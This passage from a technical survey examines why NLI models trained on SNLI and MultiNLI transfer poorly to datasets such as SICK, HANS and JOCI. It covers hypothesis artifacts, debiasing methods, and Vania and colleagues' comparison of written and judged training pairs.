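Talman and Chatzikyriakidis suggest another cause. In SNLI, two sentences contradict each other if they describe different states of affairs in the same photograph. SICK's contradiction label is closer to logical contradiction. In one SICK pair, the first sentence describes a young child running over fallen leaves and the second describes a young child lying on a gravel road covered with dead leaves. The pair is labeled neutral, since there could be two children, but BERT predicted "contradiction", which would be reasonable in SNLI.

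Bowman and colleagues had already seen this pattern when they introduced SNLI. After training on SNLI, their network scored 46.7% on SICK and labeled more of the neutral pairs as contradictions than as neutral. They suspected that this was due to differences in how the two projects had presented the labeling task.

They also took the SNLI-trained network and continued training it on SICK. It scored 80.8%, compared with 71.3% for a network trained on SICK alone. Training on SNLI therefore helped with SICK, even though the network had often mislabeled SICK pairs before it was trained on any. Part of the gain may have come from better representations of words, since SICK has only 4,500 training pairs.

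The narrower notion of contradiction explains some of the errors, but probably not most of them. Of 19 randomly chosen errors that two of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's networks made on SICK, six are neutral pairs that the network labeled contradictions. That is the most common type, but the other 13 errors fall into five other types. For example, BERT labeled the pair "There is no one typing" and "Someone is typing on a keyboard" neutral, though the sentences contradict each other under either convention.

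Kalouli and colleagues relabeled SICK under guidelines that assume, as SNLI's do, that both sentences describe the same people. The strict version changed about 11% of the labels. Even if BERT had been wrong on all of those pairs before and right on all of them afterwards, its score would have risen only to about 68%. This is a rough upper limit, and it is too low if SNLI's writers had a still broader idea of contradiction, which they may have had.

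### Judged pairs with SNLI's own rule

One test set keeps the genre and convention of SNLI but uses a program to form the pairs. Glockner, Shwartz and Goldberg (2018), in *Breaking NLI Systems with Sentences that Require Simple Lexical Inferences*, took premises from SNLI's training data and replaced a single word or short phrase in each, for example changing "The man is holding a saxophone" to "The man is holding an electric guitar". Three workers then judged each pair, assuming that both sentences described the same event, which makes the example a contradiction.

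Three networks trained on SNLI scored between 84.7% and 87.9% on SNLI's test set, but only 51.9% to 65.6% on the 8,193 new pairs. Differences in genre or in the meaning of the labels can't explain that drop. The pairs aren't hard for people either, since Glockner and colleagues estimate human accuracy at 94.1%.

The networks lacked information about particular words. A fourth network, KIM, which can look up relations between words in WordNet, lost only 5.1 points. Another, ESIM, labeled 40.2% of the pairs correctly when no contradiction in its training data contained the same two words, one in each sentence, and 98.5% when at least 100 did. The networks scored from 86% to nearly 100% on synonyms, but Glockner and colleagues attribute this to the large overlap between the sentences, which would lead a network to label the pair "entailment" whether or not it had learned what the words mean.

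Because 87% of the new pairs are contradictions, always answering "contradiction" would have beaten every network, including KIM. Low scores on this set therefore mean that a model misses contradictions between nearly identical sentences, not that it is poor at inference in general.

Adding MultiNLI to the training data raised the three networks' scores by 6 to 14 points. Adding SciTail, a judged dataset, changed them by no more than 3 points. SciTail is much smaller, has no contradictions and covers science, so this comparison does not show that written pairs are better training material.

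### Training a model to ignore the hypothesis clues

If the writers' habits do cause poor transfer, a model that ignores them should transfer better. Belinkov and colleagues tested this with two training methods. They first tried both on their toy language, in which a final *c* marks every entailed hypothesis in the training data. As expected, an ordinary model was right only half the time on clean data, but both methods reached 100% accuracy with strong enough settings.

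The methods start from a change of target. Instead of predicting the label, a model could predict the premise from the hypothesis and the label, and the *c* would be no help with that. By Bayes' rule,

p(premise | label, h) = p(label | premise, h) × p(premise | h) / p(label | h).

Belinkov and colleagues treat p(premise | h) as a constant. The quantity to maximize is then

log p(label | premise, h) − log p(label | h).

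The first term rewards the model for predicting the right label from both texts. The second penalizes it if the label can be predicted from the hypothesis alone. The two methods estimate this second term differently.

Method 1 adds a hypothesis-only classifier that shares the model's hypothesis encoder. The classifier learns to predict the label, while the encoder is trained to retain less of the information the classifier can use. The weight α sets the size of the penalty, and the weight β controls the classifier's training.

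Method 2 replaces the premise with one from another pair in a share α of the training examples. The model then maximizes

(1 − α) log p(label | premise, h) − α log p(label | random premise, h).

If it can still predict the label with the wrong premise, it must be relying on the hypothesis, and the second term penalizes this.

Method 2 has two weaknesses. First, a hypothesis is usually neutral toward a random premise, so when the original label was neutral, the method penalizes an answer that is still correct. Second, in the derivation, Belinkov and colleagues replace the negative log of an average probability with the average of the negative logs and treat the result as a lower bound, when it is an upper bound. If the label's probability is 0.9 with one random premise and 0.1 with another, the negative log of the average, 0.5, is 0.69, but the average of the negative logs is 1.20. Raising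 an upper bound does not necessarily raise the quantity below it, which may be one reason Method 2 proved unstable.

### Gains that end at the majority share

Belinkov and colleagues trained on SNLI and tested on twelve targets: the other datasets in Poliak and colleagues' study (with MultiNLI counted twice), the Hard items of SNLI, and a diagnostic set from the GLUE benchmark. For each target, they tried 36 combinations of α and β and kept the one that did best on the target's development set. Method 1 improved the score on nine targets, mostly by less than 2 points. Method 2 improved it on only five, but by up to 31 points.

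Four of those five results are close to the majority baselines that Poliak and colleagues published. The table adds Belinkov and colleagues' gains to their ordinary model's scores and compares the sums with the baselines. The last column gives the SNLI score of the model chosen for each target. The ordinary model scored 84.22% on SNLI.

| Target | Ordinary model | Method 2 | Majority baseline | Chosen model on SNLI |
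|---|---|---|---|---|
| SICK | 25.64% | 56.75% | 56.87% | 75.29% |
| SPR | 52.48% | 65.42% | 65.44% | 70.21% |
| FN+ | 50.87% | 57.03% | 57.48% | 83.78% |
| Add-One | 66.15% | 83.46% | 85.27% | 34.59% |

None of the four scores exceeds its baseline. A model could reach all of them by giving nearly every pair the same label, without becoming any better at inference.

The model chosen for Add-One almost certainly gave nearly every pair in that dataset the dataset's most frequent label. It scored 34.59% on SNLI, where always giving one label scores 34.28%, so it had lost nearly all ability to tell the labels apart. The other three models still got 70% to 84% of SNLI right, so they must have used several labels there, but they may also have given almost every pair in their target datasets the most frequent label. Matching the accuracy of always giving that label does not prove this, since a model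 can reach the same score with a mixture of answers, but coincidence is unlikely for SICK and SPR, where the differences are 0.12 and 0.02 points.

The researchers chose the settings in a way that makes such results likely. If no setting transfers well to an unbalanced dataset, the one with the best development score may be one that makes the model predict the most frequent label more often. Method 2's large gains are therefore poor evidence that ignoring hypothesis clues improves transfer. The fifth gain, of 4.7 points, was on the GLUE diagnostic set.

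### The unusually low SICK baseline

The 31-point gain on SICK also looks large because the ordinary model did so badly. It scored 25.64%, less than it would have scored by always answering "entailment". Talman and Chatzikyriakidis trained a similar network on SNLI, and it scored 54.5% on SICK. Mismatched labels cannot explain the difference, because SICK uses the same three labels as SNLI, as Belinkov and colleagues note in their appendix.

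Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2019), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, later found several faults in the code and data. The code made errors in condensing a sentence into one vector, and it averaged the training loss over each batch of examples instead of adding it up. It also kept words missing from its vocabulary, which the original InferSent removes, and it skipped some examples while preparing the target datasets. With these faults corrected and a smaller encoder, the ordinary model scored 54.09% on SICK, in line with Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's result. They do not identify in the appendix which fault had lowered the score. Method 2's 56.75% would be a gain of less than 3 points over 54.09%.

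Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues also reran the two methods with the corrected code, and both scored 49.77% on SICK, below the ordinary model. But they list identical accuracies for the two methods on all twelve targets, to two decimal places. Different training methods would hardly ever produce identical results, so one column is probably a copy of the other.

### Debiasing with a stronger model

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues proposed two methods. Both train a hypothesis-only model alongside the main one and discard it afterwards. The first, a product of experts, multiplies the two models' probabilities for each label during training and scores the result. When the hypothesis-only model gives the right answer, the main model learns little from that example.

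The second method, debiased focal loss, multiplies the main model's loss on each example by (1 − b)², where b is the probability that the hypothesis-only model gives to the correct label. An example with b = 0.9 gets a weight of 0.01, while one with b = 1/3, where the hypothesis gives no clue to the label, gets 0.44.

The table shows how BERT did on the judged and recast datasets after training on SNLI with each method. The majority baselines come from Poliak and colleagues.

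| Target | Kind | Majority baseline | Ordinary training | Focal loss | Product of experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | Judged | 42.4% | 69.5% | 70.2% | 70.1% |
| SciTail | Judged | 60.0% | 67.6% | 69.3% | 71.4% |
| Add-One | Judged | 85.3% | 87.3% | 88.9% | 87.9% |
| SICK | Judged | 56.9% | 57.1% | 57.9% | 57.3% |
| JOCI | Judged | 57.3% | 50.1% | 51.1% | 50.9% |
| SPR | Recast | 65.4% | 59.9% | 61.4% | 62.5% |
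| FN+ | Recast | 57.5% | 53.2% | 54.8% | 53.5% |
| DPR | Recast | 50.0% | 49.5% | 50.7% | 50.1% |

Both methods improved every score in the table, but the largest gain was 3.8 points. The researchers again chose settings separately for each target, an advantage ordinary training did not have. That choice alone may explain some of the smaller gains. On MultiNLI, scores did not really improve and in most cases fell slightly. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues had expected no improvement there, because MultiNLI's artifacts resemble SNLI's.

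Results varied much more between the judged datasets than between training with and without debiasing. BERT trained on SNLI without debiasing scored 27 points above the majority baseline on MPE and 7 points below it on JOCI. The MPE result shows that a model trained on written pairs can do well on judged ones. In 2017, the best model trained on MPE's own data scored 56.3%, 13 points below the SNLI-trained BERT, though the older model lacked BERT's pretraining.

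MPE may suit an SNLI-trained model because its premises are captions from the same photo collection as SNLI's, and the two datasets may share some captions. Seeing four captions of one photograph also encourages annotators to imagine a single scene, as SNLI's instructions required. If so, SICK's lack of a shared scene matters more than the fact that a program formed its pairs.

### Clues that written and judged data share

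In *Mitigating Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2019) asked whether hypothesis clues from one dataset predict labels in another. They trained a hypothesis-only model on SNLI and measured its AUC on other datasets. The AUC for a label is the chance that the model scores a random example with that label higher than a random example without it, so guessing would give 0.5. Unlike accuracy, the AUC does not depend on how common each label is.

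The AUC, averaged over the labels, was 0.85 on SNLI itself, 0.63 on MultiNLI's matched pairs and 0.51 on a part of JOCI. On SICK it was 0.63, almost the same as on MultiNLI, although nobody wrote SICK's hypotheses to fit a label. Zhang and colleagues had not expected this. Negation is a likely reason, since it is a sign of contradiction in both SNLI and SICK.

Belinkov and colleagues had drawn a different conclusion from a similar test. Their SNLI-trained hypothesis-only model fell below the majority baseline on every target they compared except MultiNLI, and they inferred that the other datasets had different artifacts. The two results are compatible. A model can rank SICK's hypotheses somewhat better than chance and still have low accuracy, because it predicts "neutral" too rarely for a dataset where most pairs are neutral.

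If SNLI's hypothesis clues are mildly helpful on SICK, relying on them is unlikely to be the main reason why SNLI-trained models do so badly there. Zhang and colleagues' attempt to remove the clues supports this. They gave each training example the weight

w = 1 / [(1 − ε) p(label | h) + ε],

with p(label | h) estimated by a hypothesis-only BERT. An example whose label the hypothesis gives away counts for less. The constant ε prevents extreme weights. Without it, an example with p(label | h) = 0.05 would get a weight of 20, but with ε at 0.1 it gets 6.9.

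With ε at 0.1, training on the reweighted SNLI raised a network's accuracy on SICK from 52.1% to 53.5% and on JOCI from 45.6% to 47.8%. Accuracy fell from 87.0% to 83.6% on SNLI and from 62.0% to 57.8% on MultiNLI's matched pairs. This pattern would be expected if the written datasets share artifacts, since a network that learns them from one dataset could use them on the other. But the gain on SICK is only 1.4 points and leaves the network below the majority baseline.

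The largest improvement came from training on MultiNLI and testing on JOCI, where accuracy rose from 41.2% to 48.8%. This was also the only combination in which the clues predicted labels worse than chance, with an AUC of 0.46. Removing hypothesis clues therefore seems to help most when they are misleading in the new dataset.

### Word overlap as a rule of inference

These methods target clues in the hypothesis alone, but written datasets also contain pair artifacts. In *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019) studied a simple one, the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis made up entirely of words from the premise. For the hypothesis "The actor paid the judge", this assumption gives the right answer when the premise is "The judge was paid by the actor" but the wrong one when it is "The actor was paid by the judge".

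Few of MultiNLI's training examples contradict the assumption that a premise entails any hypothesis built entirely from its words. Of the training hypotheses built this way, 2,158 are entailed and 261 are not, so the assumption is right 89% of the time. In 133 of the exceptions, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model could learn to label those as contradictions and keep the assumption for the rest, where it would be right 94% of the time.

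McCoy and colleagues suggest that any crowdsourced NLI dataset would make the assumption attractive to a model. Gururangan and colleagues' figures for SNLI support this for written data, since they imply that about 96% of the hypotheses containing only premise words are entailed. But crowd workers also labeled SICK, where one rule scrambles a sentence's words and so produces pairs that break the assumption. Writers rarely produce such pairs, because a contradiction with new words comes to mind more easily. How the hypotheses were made therefore matters more than whether crowd workers took part.

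To test whether models rely on the assumption, McCoy and colleagues created HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems). A program filled in 30 sentence templates to make 30,000 pairs, and every hypothesis consists of words from its premise. Half the pairs are entailments. In some of the others, the hypothesis swaps the premise's subject and object, and in some it is a piece of the premise, such as "The actor danced" from "The doctor near the actor danced". The researchers chose nouns and verbs that combine plausibly, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis just because it sounds odd.

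Four models trained on MultiNLI, including BERT, labeled nearly all of the entailments in HANS correctly but scored below 10% on most groups of non-entailed pairs, where guessing would give 50%. BERT got 39% right when the premise joined two people with "and", as in "The actor and the doctor saw the artist", but none when the hypothesis swapped the premise's subject and object. Crowd workers also found HANS harder than MultiNLI, scoring 76%, but they did equally well on both kinds of pair, so their errors had a different cause from the models' errors.

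When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs from the HANS templates to MultiNLI, about 8% of its size, most of the models did very well on HANS. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, going from 84.1% to 84.4%. But when they left out the entailed pairs with passive premises and kept the non-entailed ones, BERT got none of the omitted kind right. It had probably learned a new artifact, that a passive premise means "not entailed".

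Removing hypothesis clues does not solve this problem. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues' ordinary BERT scored 61.9% on HANS, and the versions trained to ignore hypothesis clues scored 60.4% and 60.6%. When they gave the discarded model features such as the share of words that the premise and hypothesis have in common, the focal loss raised the score to 69.3%. Those features came from the assumptions that HANS tests, so the researchers had to know which artifact to remove.

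### How much one training run can show

Most of the comparisons above rest on one or a few training runs, which can be misleading when a model is tested on unfamiliar data. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MultiNLI 100 times, varying only the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples.

All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the MultiNLI development pairs. On HANS, their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on non-entailed pairs with scrambled words, and from 0% to 66% on pairs that swapped subject and object. A test on MultiNLI could not have distinguished the models that did best on HANS from those that did worst.

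McCoy and colleagues think that training can end in many different solutions that fit the data equally well. Word order decides the label in so few MultiNLI pairs that a model can do well without learning to use it, and chance decides whether it learns. Differences of a point or two between training methods on SICK or JOCI may be partly due to the same kind of luck. The loss of more than 30 points from SNLI to SICK is harder to attribute to luck, because all six of Talman and Chatzikyriakidis's networks showed it.

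### Models without a single source dataset

Researchers still often train a separate model for each dataset. Feng and Bikakis (2026) did so for SNLI, MultiNLI and SICK in *Learning Proposition-Level Links from Sentence-Level Supervision for Neuro-Symbolic NLI*. Their system translates each sentence into a logical formula, links the parts of the two formulas with a small neural network, and makes the final decision with a logic program.

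Their results cover transfer from whole sentences to short phrases, but not from one dataset to another. A network trained on whole sentences did poorly at linking short phrases such as "dog runs" and "dog moves". Training it for that task, using only the labels of the whole pairs, raised the system's accuracy by 11 to 27 points. So even within one dataset, a model can depend heavily on the form of the texts it was trained on.

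Large language models allow a different comparison because they can label pairs without first being trained on SNLI or any other single NLI dataset. GPT-4o's SNLI scores in Ignatev and colleagues' study show that such a model can do well on written pairs, but not whether it would do worse on SICK or SciTail. For a fair comparison, researchers would have to tell the model whether the two sentences describe the same scene, since that decides the label of many SICK pairs, and account for the possibility that the model saw these public datasets during training.

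## Writing and judging compared on the same text and budget

SNLI and SICK differ in size, label balance and instructions as well as in who produced the sentences, so comparing them cannot isolate the effect of writing. Vania and colleagues removed most of these differences by collecting five new datasets from two sources of text, hiring workers on one platform, and spending the same amount on written and judged data from each source. They concluded that written examples "appear to be far superior" as training data, but their results support a weaker conclusion.

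### Three ways to collect pairs

In the writing protocol, copied from MultiNLI, workers wrote one hypothesis per label for each premise. The premises came from Gigaword, a large news archive, and from Wikipedia. Workers were asked not to use outside knowledge about people or places they recognized. The resulting datasets are called Base-News and Base-Wiki.

The similarity protocol paired existing sentences from the same two sources. A program converted every sentence into 300 numbers based on its words, picked sentences at random as queries, and retrieved the 1,000 most similar sentences for each. Sentences with similar wording can be about unrelated topics, and taking the closest matches would have produced too few entailments. The program therefore reranked the candidates by a weighted sum of features, such as the share of the query's words, noun phrases, subjects and names that also occurred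 in the retrieved sentence. It also checked whether two news sentences came from the same month, or two Wikipedia sentences from the same article. The highest-scoring pairs became Sim-News and Sim-Wiki.

To choose the weights and cut-offs, Vania and colleagues used a RoBERTa model trained on SNLI, MultiNLI and Adversarial NLI (ANLI), a dataset whose writers tried to fool existing models. They searched for the settings that minimized

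D = sum over labels of ⅓ × log [⅓ / q(label)],

where q(label) is the share of pairs to which the model gave that label. D is zero when the model predicts all three labels equally often. The workers' labels turned out less balanced, with entailments making up only 22% of Sim-News and 24% of Sim-Wiki.

The translation protocol, which produced the Translate-Wiki dataset, started from WikiMatrix, a collection of matched Wikipedia sentences in different languages. Some are translations of each other, and others were written independently about the same subject. Vania and colleagues took English sentences matched with German, French, Indonesian, Japanese or Czech ones and machine-translated the foreign sentence into English. The two English sentences in each pair might mean the same thing, overlap in meaning or have little in common. The researchers did not rerank the pairs because the RoBERTa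 model already predicted a nearly even mix of labels.

Workers then gave each automatically formed pair a single label, or marked that they did not understand it. Vania and colleagues set pay with a tool that surveys workers about how long a task takes and aims for $15 an hour. Workers earned $0.40 for writing a news hypothesis and $0.30 for a Wikipedia one, and $0.175 for judging a news pair and $0.15 for a Wikipedia pair. At $15 an hour, that allows 96 seconds to write a news hypothesis and 42 seconds to judge a news pair. Each news dataset cost $1,791 and each Wikipedia dataset $1,445, which paid for about 3,000 written pairs or more than 6,000 judged ones.

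### How far the workers agreed

For each dataset, four more workers labeled about 250 pairs, which became the test set. As in SNLI, a gold label required a majority of the five labels. Vania and colleagues dropped the pairs without a majority label.

| Dataset | Method | Training pairs | Test pairs | Single labels matching gold | No gold label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-News | Writing | 2,734 | 226 | 78.7% | 13.1% |
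| Base-Wiki | Writing | 2,740 | 234 | 76.4% | 10.0% |
| Sim-News | Similarity | 6,627 | 219 | 72.9% | 15.8% |
| Sim-Wiki | Similarity | 6,174 | 229 | 74.1% | 11.9% |
| Translate-Wiki | Translation | 6,189 | 222 | 72.8% | 14.6% |

Workers agreed more on written pairs, by about 6 points for news and 2 for Wikipedia. Agreement was higher still in MultiNLI, where 88.7% of individual labels matched the gold label and only 1.8% of pairs had no gold label. Base-News and Base-Wiki followed MultiNLI's protocol closely, so Vania and colleagues suspect that their lower agreement came from using a different pool of workers. If so, the choice of workers affected agreement more than the choice between writing and judging did.

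Some of the judged pairs have the same reference problem as SICK. In Sim-Wiki, the premise "Its flowers are pale yellow to white and spherical" and the hypothesis "Its flowers are funnel-shaped and pink to white" are labeled a contradiction, although the sentences may well describe two different plants. The example of a contradiction in the instructions paired a kitten with a puppy, which encourages workers to assume that both sentences describe the same scene, but sentences that a program matches from different articles have no shared scene.

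### Give-away words and shared words

Vania and colleagues looked for words that give away the label, using PMI, the measure that Gururangan and colleagues had used on SNLI. They compared about 3,000 training pairs from each dataset. The words most strongly tied to contradiction were "never", "no" and "any" in Base-News, and "never", "not" and "any" in Base-Wiki. The instructions' example of an incorrect sentence contains no negation, so the writers did not copy the negation from there.

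None of these words is among the top three for contradiction in the judged datasets. In Translate-Wiki, the strongest are "brought", "maintain" and "will", with PMI values of 0.45 or less, compared with 1.07 for "never" in Base-News. But Sim-Wiki has strong give-away words: "census" (0.88), "population" (0.86) and "2010" (0.82). They probably come from Wikipedia's many sentences giving a town's population at the 2010 census, since two of these with different figures look like a contradiction. Nobody wrote those sentences to fit a label, but the search often paired them.

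The difference in word overlap is much larger and in the opposite direction. The table gives the average overlap in the training data, as a share of all distinct words in the pair. The MultiNLI sample consists of about 3,000 randomly selected pairs.

| Dataset | Entailment | Contradiction | Neutral | Entailment minus contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | 25.2% | 17.3% | 15.4% | 7.9 |
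| Base-News | 23.5% | 18.4% | 18.1% | 5.1 |
| Base-Wiki | 31.2% | 23.4% | 22.7% | 7.8 |
| Sim-News | 46.6% | 21.8% | 23.0% | 24.8 |
| Sim-Wiki | 52.7% | 31.7% | 29.7% | 21.0 |
| Translate-Wiki | 41.3% | 20.0% | 24.6% | 21.3 |

The selection features favor sentence pairs that share words, although Vania and colleagues had not expected the features to affect the labels much. They cannot fully explain the gap, because Translate-Wiki was not reranked and has about the same gap. A likelier cause is that when one existing sentence entails another, the two are often nearly identical. In one Sim-News entailment, the two sentences about the company GrandMet differ only in whether they call Pillsbury a "frozen foods manufacturer" or a "food group". A person writing an entailment can instead summarize a long sentence in a few new words, as one worker did with "The city is looking to get more money for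 Mardi Gras".

Hypothesis length is also a clue in Translate-Wiki, where entailed hypotheses average 18.6 words, neutral ones 16.0 and contradictory ones 14.2. In Base-News the three averages are within 0.6 words of one another. So judging removed the negation clue but left other hypothesis artifacts and a stronger pair artifact.

### Hypothesis-only models that barely learned

Vania and colleagues also trained RoBERTa on the hypotheses alone. The table compares models trained on each dataset's own hypotheses with a model trained on hypotheses from the MultiNLI sample. The majority baselines come from the label shares in the test sets.

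| Test set | Majority baseline | Trained on same dataset | Trained on MultiNLI sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base-News | 38.1% | 47.8% | 46.5% |
| Base-Wiki | 35.5% | 32.1% | 50.4% |
| Sim-News | 44.3% | 38.8% | 33.3% |
| Sim-Wiki | 45.0% | 44.6% | 38.4% |
| Translate-Wiki | 40.5% | 32.4% | 36.2% |

Of the models trained on the new datasets, only the Base-News model beat the baseline on its own test set. Vania and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this. The training sets are small, and the judged data may have produced low scores because its quality is poor rather than because its hypotheses have few clues.

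The Base-Wiki result supports that caution. On all five new test sets, the Base-Wiki model's score matches the share of contradictions to one decimal place, so the model almost certainly answered "contradiction" every time and had learned nothing, even though "never" is more strongly tied to contradiction in Base-Wiki than in any of the other datasets.

The model trained on MultiNLI's hypotheses scored 50.4% on Base-Wiki, about 15 points above the baseline. Base-Wiki therefore contains clues similar to MultiNLI's, even though different workers, recruited in a different way, wrote it about different text. On the judged test sets, the same model scored between 33% and 38%, close to random guessing among three labels. The judged hypotheses so lack MultiNLI's clues, but this test cannot show whether they have strong clues of their own.

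### Accuracy on nine test sets

For the main comparison, Vania and colleagues trained RoBERTa on complete pairs and tested it on the five new test sets, MultiNLI's development set and three rounds of ANLI. Each score is the median of ten training runs. To save space, the table shows one average for the three ANLI rounds, but the last column counts them separately, as Vania and colleagues did.

| Trained on | MultiNLI | Base-News | Base-Wiki | Sim-News | Sim-Wiki | Translate-Wiki | ANLI | Mean of nine |
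|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | 83.9% | 79.0% | 61.3% | 76.7% | 57.5% | 58.1% | 29.7% | 56.2% |
| Base-News | 83.1% | 79.4% | 76.1% | 57.5% | 61.6% | 58.1% | 31.1% | 56.6% |
| Base-Wiki | 54.0% | 77.0% | 74.2% | 58.5% | 62.0% | 61.3% | 31.9% | 53.6% |
| Sim-News | 79.5% | 53.3% | 56.0% | 65.8% | 59.8% | 66.2% | 31.4% | 52.8% |
| Sim-Wiki | 64.7% | 62.0% | 62.8% | 64.8% | 64.9% | 69.1% | 31.9% | 53.8% |
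| Translate-Wiki | 50.9% | 48.5% | 54.9% | 60.7% | 58.1% | 67.1% | 32.8% | 48.7% |

On news, writing scores higher than similarity pairing, 56.6% to 52.8%. On Wikipedia the two are nearly equal, at 53.6% for writing and 53.8% for similarity pairing. Only Translate-Wiki is clearly worse than the rest.

These averages depend heavily on the choice of tests. Six of the nine test sets consist of written pairs. Every model scored near chance on the three ANLI sets, so they add almost nothing to the comparison. On the other tests, models usually did best on the kind of data they were trained on. On Base-News and Base-Wiki, models trained on the two new written datasets scored 74% to 79%, while those trained on judged data scored 49% to 63%. On the three judged test sets, models trained on the new written datasets averaged 59.1% and 60.6%, compared with 63.9% for Sim-News, 66.3% for Sim-Wiki and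 62.0% for Translate-Wiki.

Written data's advantage on written tests is the larger of the two, but part of it may come from shared artifacts. A hypothesis-only model trained on Base-News scored 46.6% on Base-Wiki, so a model given both texts could also use artifacts learned from one written dataset on the other.

Models trained on judged data may likewise have relied on overlap, which helps identify entailments but hardly separates contradictions from neutral pairs. A model that recognized every entailment and gave all other pairs the more frequent of the remaining labels would score 64.4% on Sim-News, 65.5% on Sim-Wiki and 70.7% on Translate-Wiki. The models trained on these datasets scored 65.8%, 64.9% and 67.1% on their own tests, about the same or lower. On Base-News and Base-Wiki, this strategy would score 71.3% and 68.0%, and the trained models beat it by 8 and 6 points. No real model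 finds every entailment, so the models trained on judged data must have distinguished contradictions from neutral pairs to some extent. But recognizing entailments could account for most of their success.

### Scores that look misplaced

Vania and colleagues write that the Sim-Wiki model did best on the Sim-News test, but in their table it comes third, behind the models trained on Sim-News and on the MultiNLI sample. The MultiNLI model's 76.7% on that test is surprising, since the otherwise similar Base-News model scored only 57.5%. Three of the MultiNLI model's scores may be in the wrong columns. If its scores on Base-Wiki, Sim-News and Sim-Wiki were 76.7%, 57.5% and 61.3%, it would be within 0.6 points of the Base-News model on all five new test sets, and its average would not change.

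Two MultiNLI scores matter more for the comparison. The Base-Wiki model scored 77.0% on Base-News but only 54.0% on MultiNLI, although workers wrote both test sets under nearly the same instructions. The Sim-News model had the opposite pattern, scoring 53.3% on Base-News and 79.5% on MultiNLI. Swapping the two MultiNLI scores would make both rows consistent. It would also raise Base-Wiki's average to 56.5% and lower Sim-News's to 49.9%, which would put writing ahead on both sources of text.

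The odd scores could also be real, since training a large model on a few thousand examples can give erratic results. Leaving out MultiNLI gives 53.6% for Base-Wiki and 52.4% for Sim-Wiki on Wikipedia text, and 53.3% for Base-News and 49.4% for Sim-News on news text. The tie on Wikipedia is therefore weak evidence that judged data is as good as written data.

### Transfer to five other tasks

Vania and colleagues also trained BERT and RoBERTa on each dataset, then trained them further on five tasks with little training data. In COPA, the model picks the more plausible cause or effect of an event, and in MultiRC it answers questions about a paragraph. RTE is an older entailment dataset. In WiC, the model decides whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, and in WSC it decides what a pronoun refers to. The table shows how many points RoBERTa gained or lost compared with training on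 the task alone, with BERT's average in the last column.

| First trained on | COPA | MultiRC | RTE | WiC | WSC | RoBERTa mean | BERT mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI sample | −4.0 | −0.1 | +0.7 | +0.2 | −3.8 | −1.5 | 0.0 |
| Base-News | +1.0 | +0.4 | +1.1 | +0.7 | −1.9 | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Base-Wiki | −2.0 | −1.2 | +1.1 | +0.5 | −1.0 | −0.5 | +0.7 |
| Sim-News | −6.0 | −3.6 | −6.1 | −0.1 | −3.8 | −3.9 | +0.5 |
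| Sim-Wiki | −5.0 | −1.9 | −2.2 | −1.2 | −16.3 | −5.3 | +0.9 |
| Translate-Wiki | −5.0 | −2.7 | −2.5 | −1.8 | −6.7 | −3.7 | +0.6 |

The RoBERTa results are the best evidence for writing examples rather than judging them. On all five tasks, each judged dataset did worse than both new written ones, even though the judged datasets were more than twice as large. This pattern is more reliable than single figures, since COPA has only 100 validation examples and the 16.3-point loss on WSC accounts for much of Sim-Wiki's average.

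With BERT, each of the five new datasets raised the average by 0.5 to 0.9 points, and Sim-Wiki did best. Judged data harmed RoBERTa, a strong model. Written data mostly didn't harm it, but hardly helped either. Base-News raised RoBERTa's average by 0.3 points, Base-Wiki lowered it by 0.5, and the MultiNLI sample lowered it by 1.5.

### Whether writing is "far superior"

Small test sets are a weakness of the NLI comparison. The standard error of an accuracy p measured on n pairs is √(p(1 − p)/n), which is about 3.2 points for an accuracy of 65% on 225 pairs. When two models are tested on the same pairs, the standard error of the difference between them depends mainly on how often exactly one of them is right. If that happens on 30% of 225 pairs, the standard error is about √(0.3/225), or 3.7 points. An experiment would then have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of about 10 points.

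Card, Henderson and colleagues (2020), in *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility*, made similar estimates for common language benchmarks. They found that on one test set of 147 pairs, a new model would have to beat the best existing one by about 5 points for the comparison to be reliable. They also point out that small experiments tend to exaggerate the significant differences they find.

By this standard, Base-News's leads over Sim-News of 26 points on the Base-News test and 20 on the Base-Wiki test are far too large to be due to the choice of test pairs. Sim-News's leads of 8 points on its own test and on Translate-Wiki are less secure, and the 2-point difference on Sim-Wiki is too small to distinguish from chance. Averaging over several test sets reduces this kind of error, so the overall lead of 3.8 points on news is probably not due to the choice of test pairs either. But it comes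 from comparing one written dataset with one judged dataset, and more test pairs would not show whether other datasets would give the same result.

The labels in the judged training data are another weakness. Each judged training pair had one label, and only about 73% of individual labels in the judged test sets matched the gold label. Written training pairs also had one label each, but it came from the person who wrote the sentence to fit it. In MultiNLI, the writer's label matched the gold label 92.6% of the time, compared with 88.7% for individual labels overall. Written labels were therefore probably more reliable than the agreement figures suggest.

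The overlap figures for Sim-News also support this. Entailed pairs have an average overlap of 46.6% in the training data, where one worker decided the label, and 69.3% in the test data, where the majority of five decided. The test pairs were chosen at random, and in Base-News the two figures are almost the same, at 23.5% and 22.8%. Many of the Sim-News training pairs labeled as entailments would probably have lost that label, or been dropped, if five people had judged them. One published Sim-News premise, about people's anxiety over the color, pattern and cost of wallpaper, is labeled as entailing that anxiety about decorating comes from not understanding "the language of furniture, fabrics and decorative styles", which does not follow.

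More labels per pair might have improved the judged data, but with three labels each, the budget for Sim-News would have bought only about 2,200 training pairs, fewer than Base-News has. Vania and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that on a fixed budget it is better to label many examples once than fewer examples several times. They did not test this on their own data, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of poor pairs from that of poor labels.

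Tuning the similarity search with a model trained on written data is a smaller concern, because the model influenced only a few weights and cut-offs and did not label the pairs. Translate-Wiki needed no such tuning and still gave the worst results on the NLI tests.

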